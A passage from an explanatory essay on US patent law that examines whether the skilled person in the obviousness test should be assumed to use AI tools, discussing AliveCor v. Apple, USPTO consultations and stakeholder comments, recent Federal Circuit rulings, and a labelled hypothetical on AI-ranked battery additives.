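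Ni thinks that judges and examiners have generally taken tools into account even without such an instruction, and cites *Kubin*. But the method in *Kubin* would have been hard to ignore, because it was printed in a manual and recommended in the patent that disclosed the protein. Whalen's complaint is more convincing for search engines and databases, which nobody cites as prior art because they are an ordinary part of how people work. The law partly makes up for this omission by presuming that the skilled person knows every relevant document. That presumption accounts for finding information better than it accounts for noticing connections in it, and AI can help with both.

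### AliveCor v. Apple

The Federal Circuit's opinion in *Alivecor, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2025) supports a narrower conclusion than the one Ni draws from it. Ni says that the court "explicitly endorsed" a view of the skilled person that includes access to machine learning algorithms.

AliveCor held three patents on detecting irregular heartbeats with a wearable device. In one version, a smartwatch shines light into the wrist to track changes in blood volume, a technique called photoplethysmography (PPG). If the heart rate looks irregular, the watch prompts the user to record an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity and can confirm the problem. Some dependent claims, which add a feature to an earlier claim, required detecting the irregularity "using a machine learning algorithm", but none required a particular kind.

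Apple challenged the patents before the USPTO's Patent Trial and Appeal Board, using three main documents:

- Shmueli described a wrist device that monitors PPG continuously and prompts an ECG when it finds an irregularity.
- Hu, from 1997, described a machine learning system that classifies heartbeats in ECG data.
- Li, from 2012, used machine learning to reduce false alarms in intensive care, combining up to 114 features from ECG, PPG and, optionally, blood pressure.

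The Board held every claim obvious. AliveCor argued on appeal that Hu and Li had used machine learning in other ways, not in the precise way it had claimed. The Federal Circuit refused to limit Hu and Li to their own examples. Citing *KSR*, it held that a skilled person could infer that the same general approach would work on PPG data. Because AliveCor had claimed machine learning in general terms, Apple only had to show that using it "generally" was obvious. This reasoning resembles a ground for obviousness already listed in the USPTO guidance published in the Federal Register (2010), that the invention applies a known technique to a known product ready for improvement, with predictable results.

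Machine learning was therefore part of the claimed invention. The court did not consider whether engineers had used AI to develop AliveCor's watch, or whether a skilled person would have done so. Similarly, the Supreme Court held in *KSR* that adding an electronic sensor to a pedal was obvious, but that ruling is not evidence that pedal designers used electronic sensors as design tools. The law firm Fenwick's *HealthTech Patents* concludes only that adding generic AI to a health device will not make it patentable and that broad claims to AI are risky.

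Another part of the opinion weighs against Ni's reading. AliveCor complained that Apple's expert, Bernard Chaitman, knew too little about machine learning. The court upheld the Board's view that someone could qualify as a skilled person in this field without advanced expertise in computer science or machine learning. The skilled person in *AliveCor* knew that machine learning existed and what it was good for, but training a model to design drugs takes far more knowledge than that. Ni also suggests that a skilled person in pharmaceuticals can arguably use any machine learning algorithm disclosed in the prior art, which goes well beyond what the court decided.

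The Federal Circuit would not consider AliveCor's evidence of real-world success because AliveCor never put it before the Board. A judge at the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents, had earlier weighed this evidence and upheld various claims of the same patents. That judge called Apple's initial case for obviousness "strong", but found that unusual praise from the industry and a medical journal, together with some evidence of commercial success, outweighed it.

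*AliveCor* could still help a challenger argue that AI is an ordinary research tool. The Board relied on evidence that people in the field had already shown "both interest and success" in adapting machine learning to biomedical problems, and a challenger could offer similar evidence about how researchers in another field work. To show that a particular drug was obvious, however, the challenger would need a case closer to *Kubin*, in which published AI methods would have led a skilled person to that drug before the filing date, with a reasonable expectation of success.

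A ruling the following month, involving the company Recentive, does not fill this gap. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Patent Watch* reports that the court held patents ineligible if they only apply generic machine learning to new data without improving the models. The decision concerned whether the subject matter was eligible for a patent at all, and the patents again claimed machine learning itself.

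## What have patent offices asked and decided?

Courts have not yet settled whether the skilled person, such as an ordinary chemist or engineer, uses AI as a research tool. The USPTO has been asking the public about this since 2019. It asked its most detailed questions in April 2024, and industry and universities answered in detail, but surveys of its AI guidance up to May 2026 list nothing on the skilled person.

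### Early consultations, 2019 to 2023

The USPTO first raised the issue in August 2019, when it requested comments on inventions that use AI or that AI develops. It reported on the answers in October 2020. According to the USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), some commenters argued that AI would not affect the skilled person at all, because a machine is not a "person". This argument is weak, because a tool can increase what a skilled person is able to do, as a microscope does for a biologist.

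Other commenters thought the existing test could accommodate AI in any field where it mattered. Many expected AI to change how examiners and courts assess the skilled person, and some pointed out that new technology has always raised the level of skill. Others cautioned that AI had not yet reached every field and that the office should not declare otherwise.

In June 2022 the office began a series of public meetings called the AI and Emerging Technologies Partnership. Panellists at the first meeting said that the availability of AI would raise the level of skill. One thought a higher bar might be appropriate, particularly where AI use was common, and added that AI might draw on fields nobody would expect a human to search. Another was unsure how much this should matter, since examiners always judge obviousness against prior art documents.

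The next request, in February 2023, was about inventorship, but the office also asked what it should study next. Many commenters named obviousness, and some made opposing proposals. AUTM, an association of people who manage university patents and licences, was among those who said that using AI to develop an invention should not make it obvious, or even more likely to be obvious. Others wanted AI's contribution to an invention to count as obvious, either automatically or unless the applicant could show otherwise. The USPTO cites two comments for these proposals, one from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation and one submitted jointly by the Public Innovation Project and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies. It does not say who proposed which version.

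Either version would be hard to reconcile with section 103, which forbids refusing a patent because of how someone made the invention. A chemist who got a molecule from a model would be denied a patent, or would have to prove more to get one, even though a chemist who thought of the same molecule unaided could patent it. AUTM's view fits the statute better, but it leaves open what becomes obvious once a whole field uses the same model.

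### The 2024 questions

The USPTO published fifteen questions on 30 April 2024, held a listening session on 25 July and accepted written answers until 29 July. It stressed that the questions did not imply any position and were not guidance. Questions 1 to 5 were about AI-generated documents, questions 6 to 11 were about the skilled person, and questions 12 to 15 were mostly about possible guidance, foreign practice and changes to the statute.

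In question 6 the office asked whether the "person" must be human, and how AI affects the level of skill. It mentioned the speed of innovation and the sophistication of the technology, two of the *GPAC* factors. Fast innovation has usually been a sign that people in a field are capable. If the speed comes from AI, someone has to decide how much of the AI's capability to credit to those people.

In Question 7, the office asked how it should find out which AI tools are in common use and whether it should presume that the skilled person knows and uses them. Examiners see the application but not the work behind it, and applicants seldom have to reveal whether they used AI. Ni quotes Kathi Vidal, then the USPTO's director, as saying in May 2024 that the office was not adding any new requirement to disclose AI use. Examiners therefore have no routine way to learn how common AI use is in a particular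 field.

In question 8, the office asked about common knowledge and the meaning of words in claims. Examiners can sometimes treat a fact as common knowledge without citing a document. A chatbot can retrieve facts that hardly anyone in the field remembers, so if everything it can retrieve counts as common knowledge, examiners have much less to prove. The chatbot might also suggest a meaning for a technical term that practitioners would not have had in mind.

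Question 9 covered the obviousness decision itself, in four parts:

- whether the limit to analogous art still makes sense when AI can search every field;
- whether AI supplies new reasons to modify the prior art, or makes more things obvious to try;
- how to judge a reasonable expectation of success when an AI system can give a different answer each time;
- how to weigh objective indicia such as the failure of others or simultaneous invention.

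The last part is awkward because the tools keep changing. If several companies failed to solve a problem before a useful AI model existed, their failure is weak evidence of how hard the problem was after the model became available.

Question 10 was about dates. Examiners must judge obviousness as of the filing date, but a model trained later may have learned from the applicant's own publication or from other people's work that built on it. Such a model could produce the invention easily because of that training, even if the invention was not obvious at filing.

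Question 11 extended the inquiry to enablement, the requirement that a patent teach the skilled person to make and use the invention. Courts ask whether that person would need undue experimentation, weighing considerations known as the *Wands* factors. If the skilled person has AI, more inventions may be obvious, but applicants may also be able to explain less. An applicant who wants examiners to assume that the skilled person lacks AI when they assess obviousness might want them to assume the opposite when they assess enablement.

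### How much AI should the skilled person have?

Technology companies made the clearest case for raising the standard. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) argued that AI had already raised the level of ordinary skill in some fields and would probably raise it in others. The association compared AI to computer-aided design, which lets engineers do more than they could with slide rules even though the computer is not itself a skilled person. It did not want a uniform rule, because AI would leave the level of skill unchanged in fields that rarely use it. It also thought that "person" need not mean a human, but considered this unimportant because AI makes human workers more capable anyway.

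This position is milder than either of the 2023 proposals for which the USPTO cites CCIA's joint comment. It also has a better legal basis because it depends on what people in the field generally do, not on how the applicant worked.

The App Association, which represents small software developers, took a similar practical view but insisted that the skilled person is human. Its *Comments of ACT* (2024) would give that person "well-known and commonly used AI available in the relevant field". As an alternative, the association suggested AI equivalent to whatever the inventor used. That alternative is a mistake, because a company that had built a unique system would have its inventions judged against an imaginary person who had one too, even if nobody else in the field did. The association also said that AI should not affect what counts as common knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with letting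 the skilled person use it. Part of its motive was to prevent patents on "simple, broad, or frivolous inventions", because it believes that low-quality patents encourage abusive lawsuits.

The Intellectual Property Owners Association has more than 125 member companies, and its 2024 board included people from Google and Apple as well as Amgen and Pfizer. Perhaps for that reason, its answer was a compromise. Its *Comments regarding the impact of the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2024) accepted that AI might make the skilled person more capable, but said that examiners should still apply the existing framework case by case. It emphasised that the test is whether an invention would be obvious to a human mind of ordinary skill and creativity. It also said that before an examiner counts AI as one of the skilled person's tools, "attributes of the AI model must be understood and guardrails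 applied". In practice this would make it harder to cite the skilled person's use of AI when rejecting a claim, because the examiner would first have to learn a good deal about a particular model.

Universities were more worried that the standard would rise too far. AUTM (2024), whose members filed over 160,000 patents for academic inventors between 2013 and 2022, warned against creating a "superhuman PHOSITA" who would make breakthroughs unpatentable. It accepted that AI might one day change what the skilled person finds obvious, but wanted a high bar for recognising such a change, because people can absorb only so much information.

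That reason is not very convincing, because the law already presumes that the skilled person knows every relevant document, which is more than any human could absorb. AUTM also described its own innovators as early adopters of AI tools. If university researchers adopt new tools quickly, it is harder to argue that those tools are beyond ordinary skill.

Ni reports two objections from drug companies. Amgen argued that a person with access to AI has extraordinary skill, not ordinary skill. This may be true when few people have the tool, but it can't be true once most people in the field use it, because "ordinary" is a comparison with the rest of the field. Amgen's argument works only if ordinary skill is always measured by what people can do unaided. *Kubin* suggests that it isn't, because the court in that case assumed researchers had reliable cloning methods.

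The other objection came from PhRMA, the trade association for large American drug companies. It said that AI drug discovery was recent and highly experimental, and that companies used different models in different areas. The claim that the technology is recent and experimental becomes less persuasive as AI spreads. Even in 2024, BIO, the biotechnology trade association, called AI tools "increasingly common, though not ubiquitous" among its members in comments on that year's inventorship guidance. Both statements can be true, because a company may use AI every day to search papers or design trials and still regard AI-designed molecules as an experiment. PhRMA's point about different models is stronger, because evidence that drug companies "use AI" does not show what an ordinary chemist could do with it on a particular task.

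Hardly anyone asked for a new statute. CCIA saw no need for one, the Intellectual Property Owners Association recommended against amending the Patent Act, and AUTM had no changes to suggest. AIPLA (2024), an association of intellectual property lawyers whose comments dealt mainly with AI-generated documents, thought that existing laws and procedures could address some of the concerns. But CCIA thinks existing law already treats the skilled person as having AI in many fields, while AUTM thinks existing law should keep that from happening too soon.

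### Finding out which tools people use

The submissions were less helpful on how an examiner would establish that an AI tool is ordinary. CCIA thought the USPTO could rely on its existing programmes, which send examiners to visit companies and bring in outside experts to teach them about technology. The App Association complained that the teaching programme left out AI. The association wanted the office to write a report for examiners on commonly used tools and to keep consulting industry so that the report stayed accurate.

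The Intellectual Property Owners Association proposed looking at which tools people in the field could get and frequently used when the applicant filed. It suggested deciding this the same way examiners decide whether a document was publicly accessible, but that test requires only that the public could have found the document. A thesis in a library can therefore be prior art even if nobody has read it, whereas the availability of a model that nobody downloaded isn't evidence of ordinary skill.

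AUTM relied even more on accessibility. It suggested a public index of AI tools and said it was not helpful for the office to judge which ones the skilled person is presumed to know and use. It said examiners should consider whether people could find and use the tool and what publications taught about applying it in the field. AUTM presumably wanted an objective test that would restrain examiners. But such a test could raise the standard faster than a test of common use, because companies publish many powerful models long before most researchers adopt them. AUTM partly addressed this by saying that a tool should count as "available" only if someone skilled in the relevant field, who may not be a computer scientist, can use it.

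Applicants would be a more direct source of evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress updated in January 2026, reports that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation had asked the office to make applicants explain how AI had helped them. The intellectual property section of the American Bar Association opposed making applicants disclose their use of AI tools. Both were commenting on the 2024 inventorship guidance, but applicants' disclosures would be just as useful for working out what is ordinary in a field, though they would cover only people who apply for patents.

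### Distant fields, unpredictable outputs and later data

The sharpest disagreement was over analogous art. CCIA thought that AI's ability to connect unrelated fields lowered the barrier to using documents from them. It said an examiner should still give some reason to believe that AI would make the connection. Its example was a model of how added impurities behave in semiconductors, which might well include information about metals but probably not about making paint. CCIA wanted the USPTO to say explicitly that AI can reduce what examiners have to show to use such documents.

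The Intellectual Property Owners Association answered the same question by saying that AI changes nothing, because being able to find a distant document quickly does not give anyone a reason to look for it. AUTM also wanted no change and noted that American examiners already search more widely than European ones.

In discussing reasons to modify the prior art, CCIA expected more ideas to become obvious to try as AI improved. It acknowledged that AI could also favour the applicant, because nobody can practically try every suggestion from a system that produces an overwhelming number of them. AUTM preferred to rely on what publications actually suggested, including those by researchers who had used AI, and saw no point in speculating about what a model might suggest in future.

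CCIA and AUTM also considered AI systems that give varying answers. CCIA compared them to a die. You can't predict the next roll, but you know it won't be a seven. Likewise, a system might propose a different design every time, and nearly all of them might work, so what matters is how likely a proposal is to succeed. AUTM would let an AI prediction support an expectation of success only if the tool had been shown to perform at least as well as the best accepted non-AI method. This is a sensible addition to CCIA's argument, because without a check like this nobody knows how likely the model's proposals are to succeed.

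The submissions differed on dates mainly because they addressed different uses of AI. The Intellectual Property Owners Association considered cases where someone offers a model's output as evidence. It wanted proof that the model was available before the filing date, and that neither its training data nor any other material used to produce the output dated from after the filing date. CCIA thought examiners should generally not rely on a specific system's output, but should take into account the general trend of AI raising the level of skill in a field. This avoids the problem of later data, but an examiner who relies only on a trend may find it hard to explain why a particular claim is obvious.

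AUTM also considered a case where a model's code and some new data were both public before the filing date, but nobody had yet trained the model on that data. It tentatively answered that whether the skilled person would have done so depends on common practice in the field.

The groups mostly accepted that AI could count toward enablement. The Intellectual Property Owners Association said an examiner could consider whether a tool had reduced the experimentation a reader would need. CCIA contrasted programming, where AI can write the missing code, with drug discovery, where it may return many failures that people have to rule out by experiment. That contrast was reasonable in 2024, but it depends on how good the tools are, and CCIA expected them to improve. AUTM again wanted validation against real-world results in unpredictable fields. It suggested that applicants label each example in a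 patent as real, prophetic or simulated, so readers would know whether anyone had done the experiment.

### What the USPTO did next

The USPTO has published a good deal about AI since 2024, but most of it is not about obviousness. In February 2024, two months before it asked the questions, the office issued *Updated Guidance for Making a Proper Determination of Obviousness* and said it would add the text to its examination manual in due course. In *U.S. Patent Office Updates Guidance on Obviousness but Sidesteps Use of AI*, the law firm Manatt wrote that the document did not significantly change how examiners assess obviousness. The guidance encouraged them to be flexible while reminding them to explain their reasons clearly.

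The Congressional Research Service sorts the USPTO's guidance from 2024 and 2025 into two subjects: whether people can patent inventions they made using AI, and whether they can patent AI technology itself. The 2024 guidance on patenting AI technology covers eligibility, or whether something is the kind of thing a patent can cover. For example, a specialised chip for running a neural network is eligible, but a general method of using a trained network to spot anomalies in data is not. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Patent Outlook for 2026* lists another eligibility memo, which the USPTO sent to examiners who handle software in August 2025. None of these rules determines whether a chemist or an engineer of ordinary skill is assumed to have AI, so the USPTO could allow many more patents on AI systems without changing the obviousness standard for a drug or a gearbox.

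The USPTO's guidance on inventions made using AI deals with inventorship. The 2024 version applied a test for joint inventors to people working with AI, to determine whether a human had contributed significantly to each claim. In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew that version entirely and said that the same inventorship standard applies to all inventions, whether or not anyone used AI.

This change could still affect arguments about obviousness. The office now compares AI to laboratory equipment, and courts already credit the skilled person with well-known laboratory techniques, as in *Kubin*. A challenger might therefore argue that the office can't treat AI as equipment when deciding who the inventor is and then ignore it when deciding what was obvious. The argument is reasonable but incomplete. Some laboratory equipment is rare, so the challenger would still have to show that people in the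 field commonly used the AI in question.

To be an inventor, a person must have an idea complete enough that only ordinary skill is needed to carry it out. If ordinary skill includes using AI, a less detailed idea might be enough. Counting AI as part of ordinary skill would then make it easier to qualify as an inventor but harder to show that the invention was not obvious.

IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (21 May 2026), the latest survey of the office's work, covers inventorship, an AI search pilot for patent applications and a tool for classifying trademarks. It mentions no guidance on the skilled person, which suggests that the 2024 consultation had not produced any by then. The survey is for practitioners, though, and is not an official statement that the office has dropped the subject.

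Politics may be part of the explanation. The 2024 request built on President Biden's executive order on AI, while the office linked its 2025 inventorship guidance to an order from President Trump. The Congressional Research Service reports that some observers saw that guidance as consistent with the administration's "pro-patent, pro-AI posture". An office with that outlook has little reason to tell examiners that AI makes more inventions obvious.

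Without specific guidance, examiners have to apply the ordinary rules from *Graham*, *GPAC* and *KSR*. Those rules allow an examiner to find that people in a field routinely use AI, but they don't specify how to establish this or what follows from it. One examiner could accept CCIA's argument about distant fields while another accepted the Intellectual Property Owners Association's opposite argument, and both could say they were applying existing law. Guidance would make such decisions more consistent within the office, though it would not bind the courts.

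### Decisions outside the United States

The USPTO also asked in 2024 whether other countries had laws or practices that dealt with these problems. The Intellectual Property Owners Association answered that this was not yet clear, and encouraged the office to work with its foreign counterparts towards a common policy. AUTM thought it was too early for a common policy, and wanted each country to try its own approach and share what worked.

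The best-known foreign decisions on AI and patents concern inventorship. Stephen Thaler, who says that his AI system conceived two inventions without human help, named the system as the inventor in patent applications around the world. The Congressional Research Service reports that the European Patent Office's Board of Appeal and appellate courts in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand all ruled that only humans can be inventors, as the Federal Circuit did in the United States. These rulings do not change the skilled-person standard, because a court can refuse to accept a machine as an inventor and still find that an ordinary engineer would have used one.

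South Africa granted Thaler a patent. But commentators note that South African law does not require substantive examination of applications, so the grant does not show that anyone there considered whether the invention was obvious.

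## Which steps of the obviousness test does AI change?

The USPTO's 2024 questions covered every step of the obviousness test, from analogous art to objective indicia, but AI probably matters most when researchers have to choose among many candidates. It matters least in supplying a reason to combine documents, because American judges already accept very general reasons.

### Searching every field

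How broadly a court describes the inventor's problem largely determines whether a document from another field is pertinent enough to count as analogous art. In the Federal Circuit case *The Nielsen Company (US), LLC v. TVision Insights, Inc* (2026), for example, Nielsen had patented a device that photographs people watching television to count and identify them. The disputed claims required the device to reduce an image's resolution and use the result to work out which way a viewer's head was turned. TVision challenged the patent using a paper by Ying-li Tian about how image resolution affects the analysis of facial expressions.

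Nielsen replied that its inventor had faced a different problem. The device's lamps came on too often, which drained power, wore them out, produced heat and annoyed the audience. The court did not accept this as the only problem, because the disputed claims never mentioned a lamp. It agreed with the Patent Trial and Appeal Board that the patent dealt with image processing, especially detecting and analysing faces. Tian's paper was clearly pertinent to that.

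The court also repeated an earlier statement that judges may consider "where an ordinarily skilled artisan would reasonably look". An engineer who describes a problem to an AI search tool searches every field at once, so on a literal reading almost anything the tool finds could qualify. But a document must also be one that would logically have "commended itself" to the inventor because of its subject matter, so how the tool ranks documents matters more than how many fields it covers. A tool that returns 3,000 documents has not drawn attention to any one of them. The case for counting a camping-tent patent would be much stronger if the tool put it at the top of the list for someone sealing off an asbestos site and explained the connection.

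In *Nielsen*, both the patent and the paper were about pictures of faces, so the case does not show that the limit has disappeared. It does suggest that broad claims are risky for applicants whatever tools people use. A broad claim tends to address a broad problem, which makes more documents pertinent, and AI makes those documents easier to find.

There is still a good reason to keep the limit. Admitting a document means assuming that the skilled person has understood it as well as found it. A search tool makes a paper on insect wings easy to find, but a battery chemist may still not see what follows from it.

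### A reason to combine

Nielsen also argued that nobody had a reason to add Tian's technique to the earlier audience-measurement systems, because nothing showed that those systems wasted computing power. TVision's expert testified that face detection can use a lot of processing and that lower resolution reduces the amount needed. He cited a scientific publication and two patents, and said Tian had explained how to detect faces in reduced images without losing accuracy. The Federal Circuit found this evidence sufficient. It quoted an earlier ruling that "universal" motivations known in a field to improve technology can justify a combination even if the documents contain no hint of it.

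Engineers nearly always want to save time and computing power. If that is enough reason to combine prior art, a chatbot that suggests the same reason adds little to what any competent expert witness could say. McDavit (2026), in *The ‘Captain Obvious’ Approach*, criticised *Nielsen* for favouring a combination assembled after the fact over asking whether anyone would actually have made it.

On 13 November, three months after *Nielsen*, the court also ruled against the patent owner in *In re Netlist*, affirming that all the challenged claims of two memory-module patents were obvious (Esfandiari, 2026, *Federal Circuit Upholds PTAB Obviousness Ruling Against Memory Module Patents*). *The ‘Captain Obvious’ Approach, Part Two* (McDavit, 2026) puts the case in the same category as *Nielsen*.

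The Federal Circuit has also recently ruled for a patent owner, so patent owners' two losses do not establish a trend. Eight days before *In re Netlist*, the court upheld findings that Google had failed to prove that three patents on hand-held virtual-reality viewers were obvious, according to *Federal Circuit Upholds PTAB Findings That Google Failed to Prove VR Viewer* (Esfandiari, 2026). That decision and *Netlist* are both precedential, so they bind later panels of the court.

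Netlist had won an earlier, nonprecedential Federal Circuit case, *Micron Technology, Inc. v. Netlist, Inc* (2026). Micron wanted to combine two designs from a single earlier document. IPWatchdog's *CAFC Affirms PTAB Rulings Upholding Netlist Patent* (2026) explains that combining them would have eliminated the increase in memory throughput that one design was meant to provide. The court upheld the patent because a challenger has to show that a skilled person "would have been motivated" to make the combination. A general wish for better performance can therefore work against a challenger if the combination would make performance worse. Simulation tools could help either party, since they may show whether the combination preserves a design's benefit.

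A challenger also needs a reason to combine two documents, even if a tool found them both. Loeb & Loeb's *Reminder Motivation to Combine Is Still Required to Render Patent Claims Obvious* (2024) describes a case in which an expert said it would have been obvious to use one measurement system in another "because both measurement systems were known". The Federal Circuit held that this was not a reason. A language model can easily write a more plausible one once somebody has named the two documents, so plausibility alone should count for little. McDavit's worry about hindsight is justified if judges accept such a reason without evidence that people in the field cared about it before the filing date. In *Nielsen*, the expert's three citations provided that evidence.

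AI could have a larger effect by changing what practitioners are willing to do. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Expert Testimony Without Express Teaching Away Was Substantial Evidence* discusses patents on testing a fetus's DNA from its mother's blood. The method adds a chemical such as formaldehyde to stop cells in the sample from breaking open, which increases the proportion of fetal DNA. The patents survived partly because of expert testimony that people in the field had no motivation to combine the earlier documents, even though no document expressly warned against it. If laboratories start following AI suggestions they would once have dismissed, such testimony will be harder to give.

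Better searching could also remove the need to show a reason to combine documents. In a January 2026 case involving Guardant, the Board had required a motivation to combine steps that one document already described together. According to Mondaq's *Single-Reference Disclosures and the Motivation-to-Combine Requirement*, the Federal Circuit held that this was a legal error because no separate analysis of motivation or expected success is necessary in such cases. The court sent the case back for the Board to decide whether the document explained the steps well enough for readers to carry them out. An AI tool that finds one obscure paper describing the whole invention may therefore do more harm to a patent than one that suggests many reasons to combine two papers.

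### Obvious to try

After *KSR*, the USPTO listed six lines of reasoning that examiners could use besides the older "teaching, suggestion, or motivation" test. The first four involve combining known elements, substituting one for another, or applying a known technique in a way people would expect to work (USPTO, 2017). AI changes these relatively little, because an engineer doesn't need a model to swap one familiar part for another.

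The fifth, obvious to try, is different because it requires a finite number of identified, predictable solutions, and a model can affect how many options a researcher faces and how predictable each one is. Ten million molecules is a finite number, so "finite" must mean something like few enough to work through. If a model ranks all ten million and a laboratory tests the top hundred, the search becomes practical.

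It is less clear whether those hundred candidates also count as "identified." Suppose the model and its data were public before the filing date, but nobody had run the model on this problem. The list of candidates did not exist, although anyone could have produced it. The gene sequence in *Kubin* was also unpublished, but the court held it obvious because a known procedure led to it. A ranking gives less definite guidance than that procedure, which led to one gene.

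An older objection to crediting the skilled person with a large search comes from *Standard Oil v. American Cyanamid* (1985), which the law firm Finnegan contrasts with *KSR*. The Federal Circuit said that the skilled person does not set out to innovate, either by "systematic research or by extraordinary insights". On this view, having a model check ten million molecules might be beyond ordinary skill because it is systematic research, even if it takes only an afternoon. *KSR* and the Norvasc decision make this hard to defend as a general rule, since both allow routine testing of options. It is more sensible to ask whether people in the field ordinarily run such searches.

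### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A battery company wants to make its battery last longer with an additive for the electrolyte, the liquid that carries charge between the electrodes. The literature lists 5,000 known additives. Five would work in this battery, but nobody knows which, and an ordinary laboratory can test only 50.

If the laboratory picks the 50 at random, each additive has a 99% chance of being left out. The laboratory therefore has about a 95% chance (0.99<sup>5</sup>) of missing all five working additives, and about a 5% chance of finding at least one.

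Now suppose the laboratory has a model with a good record. When other chemists tested its top 50 suggestions for similar batteries, 8% of them worked. If the laboratory tests 50 suggestions with the same success rate, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.92<sup>50</sup>, or about 2%. The laboratory therefore has about a 98% chance of finding at least one additive that works.

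| How the laboratory chooses | Chance of finding at least one that works | Chance that a particular additive it tests will work |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | About 5% | 0.1% |
| 500 at random | About 41% | 0.1% |
| The model's top 50 | About 98% | 8% |

A chemist with this model could reasonably expect to find *some* working additive, but a patent would cover a particular one. Suppose the applicant claims a battery containing additive X, which the model had ranked twelfth. Before anyone tested X, the chemist would have thought it had about an 8% chance of working, because on average 46 of the model's 50 suggestions fail.

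The middle row shows why a high chance of finding some working additive is not enough to make a particular one obvious. Testing ten times as many additives raises a laboratory's chance from 5% to 41%, and testing all 5,000 would make success certain, but the laboratory would still know nothing in advance about X. If the chance of finding some success were enough, a company could make every working additive obvious by buying more test equipment.

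However, an 8% chance of success does not prove that X was nonobvious. A laboratory that tests the whole list will find that X works. A challenger could argue that ordinary chemists would have found X by doing ordinary work, and that a patent would stop them from using the result. The applicant could answer that *KSR* refers to an option that leads to "anticipated success", and nobody anticipates success when the chance is 8%.

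The main disagreement is over whether the skilled person must expect the search to succeed or expect the particular compound to succeed. The English decision on Herceptin formulations favours the challenger, since it did not require the skilled person to predict which candidate would succeed. American law is less clear. The Norvasc court found one salt from a list of 53 obvious, and the model's list is about as long, but earlier patents had given chemists specific reasons to favour that salt. A ranking of twelfth might be a comparable reason if the model's scores are reliable, but a poor one if the model scores the top 50 almost equally.

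The result would be easier to predict at the extremes. If the model's record showed that additives with scores like X's worked 80% of the time, the chemist would have a reasonable expectation that X would work. If the model had ranked X 2,900th, a chemist relying on this ordinary tool would never have tried X, so the ranking would be evidence for the applicant.

### When outputs are uncertain

The 98% figure also assumes independence. This is a simplification, since it implies that the list would contain six or more working additives about a fifth of the time, although only five exist. More seriously, a model's mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose the model puts all five working additives in its top 50 for four battery designs out of five, and none of them for the fifth. Its average success rate is still 8%, but if nobody can tell in advance which kind of design they have, the chance of finding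 a working additive is 80%.

An examiner who relies on a model's average accuracy may overestimate what a chemist could have expected in a particular case. The model's accuracy on problems similar to the applicant's is more informative.

This matters even more for an untested family of compounds. Suppose nobody has tried X's family in a battery, so the model's record comes entirely from other families. If that record carries over, 50 tests still have a 98% chance of finding a working compound. If the model does no better than random selection in the new family, and working compounds are just as rare there, the chance is 5%. Without any results from the new family, a chemist has no good way to choose between these figures, which gives the applicant a strong argument that nobody could reasonably have expected success.

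That advantage would not last long, because a few published tests might show that the model works on the new family, and later applicants would have to address those tests. The uncertainty also limits what the first applicant can claim. Someone who has tested three members of the family and claims all 400 would face the objection that readers cannot tell which of the others work.

Some models also produce a different list each time. If X appears on one list in five, a laboratory that runs the model once has a 20% chance of seeing X, while one that runs it ten times has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once. But ten runs could also produce several hundred candidates, and the laboratory can test only 50. A challenger who shows that a model *can* suggest X therefore proves little without also showing how often it does so when an ordinary chemist uses it in the ordinary way, and how many of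 its other suggestions the chemist would have had to try.

For drugs, what counts as success also matters. Ni notes that companies usually file for a patent on a new molecule once they find that it is biologically active, before preclinical research begins. AI models can design such molecules and predict properties that stand in for safety and effectiveness, such as how strongly a molecule acts on its target and how fast the body clears it. Ni also cites PhRMA figures showing that only 12% of drug candidates that enter clinical trials are approved in the United States.

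A model might give a chemist reason to expect that a molecule will bind to a protein, but no reason to expect that it will help patients. The expectation of binding may be enough to make a claim to the molecule alone obvious. A claim to treating a disease with the molecule is harder to call obvious, because the chemist would need some reason to expect the treatment to work, and a prediction about binding may not be enough. AI could therefore make claims to molecules themselves, the broadest and most valuable drug claims, obvious before it affects claims to particular treatments.

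### Long-felt need and the failure of others

Objective indicia are supposed to protect courts from hindsight. If an industry wanted something for decades and nobody managed to make it, it was probably not obvious, however simple it looks now. Daniele Fabris, in *From the PHOSITA to the MOSITA* (2020), hoped that evidence of long-felt need would protect drug patents if the law replaced the skilled person with a machine of ordinary skill. Many diseases have long lacked a good treatment, and a drug that finally treats one meets a recognised need.

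One reply is that rivals with AI will meet such needs sooner, so fewer needs will last long enough to count as evidence against obviousness. The years before the tools arrived will also be weak evidence. Suppose doctors have wanted a certain drug since 1990, good design models became ordinary tools in 2026, and a company files for a patent in 2027. Rivals have had the tools for only a year, and the 36 years in which the need went unmet without them are little guide to what had become obvious by 2027.

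But the same reasoning favours an applicant who files in 2036. Ten years of failure by well-equipped rivals would be better evidence than the earlier 36 years, because those rivals had everything the skilled person is supposed to have. As AI spreads, long-felt need will probably become less common, but more persuasive where it remains. Fabris's hope is therefore most realistic for the diseases that are hardest for AI.

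The other reply concerns simultaneous invention. Companies that use similar models on the same public data may reach the same molecule within months of each other. A drug could then meet a long-felt need and still look obvious because several companies found it at about the same time.

The companies' agreement is stronger evidence of obviousness if their teams reasoned separately. If all three teams typed the same request into one model, their matching answers are closer to one piece of evidence than three. They still show that the model reliably gives that answer, which counts against the patent if chemists ordinarily use the model. But if only these three companies have access to it, their agreement shows very little about ordinary skill.

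Evidence that a drug met a long-felt need also comes late. Ni cites PhRMA's estimate that a new medicine takes ten to fifteen years to develop and costs $2.6 billion on average. An examiner reviewing an application filed near the start of that process usually cannot know whether the drug will meet the need. The evidence is more useful to an owner defending the patent in court years later. Even then, the court would have to decide whether the need lasted because nobody could think of the molecule or because trials were too expensive.

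### Commercial success, copying and praise

Commercial success is evidence against obviousness because, if a profitable product had been obvious, a rival would presumably have sold it earlier. This reasoning assumes that rivals had enough time to act. If an AI model that could suggest the product came out only three months before the filing date, it is not surprising that no rival sold it earlier. Success may also come from advertising or a strong brand, so it was already fairly weak evidence before AI.

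Copying might become slightly better evidence that an invention was not obvious. A rival with the same model could ask it for an alternative, so if the rival copies the patented product anyway, perhaps the model did not provide a good one. The rival may also have copied because it was cheaper.

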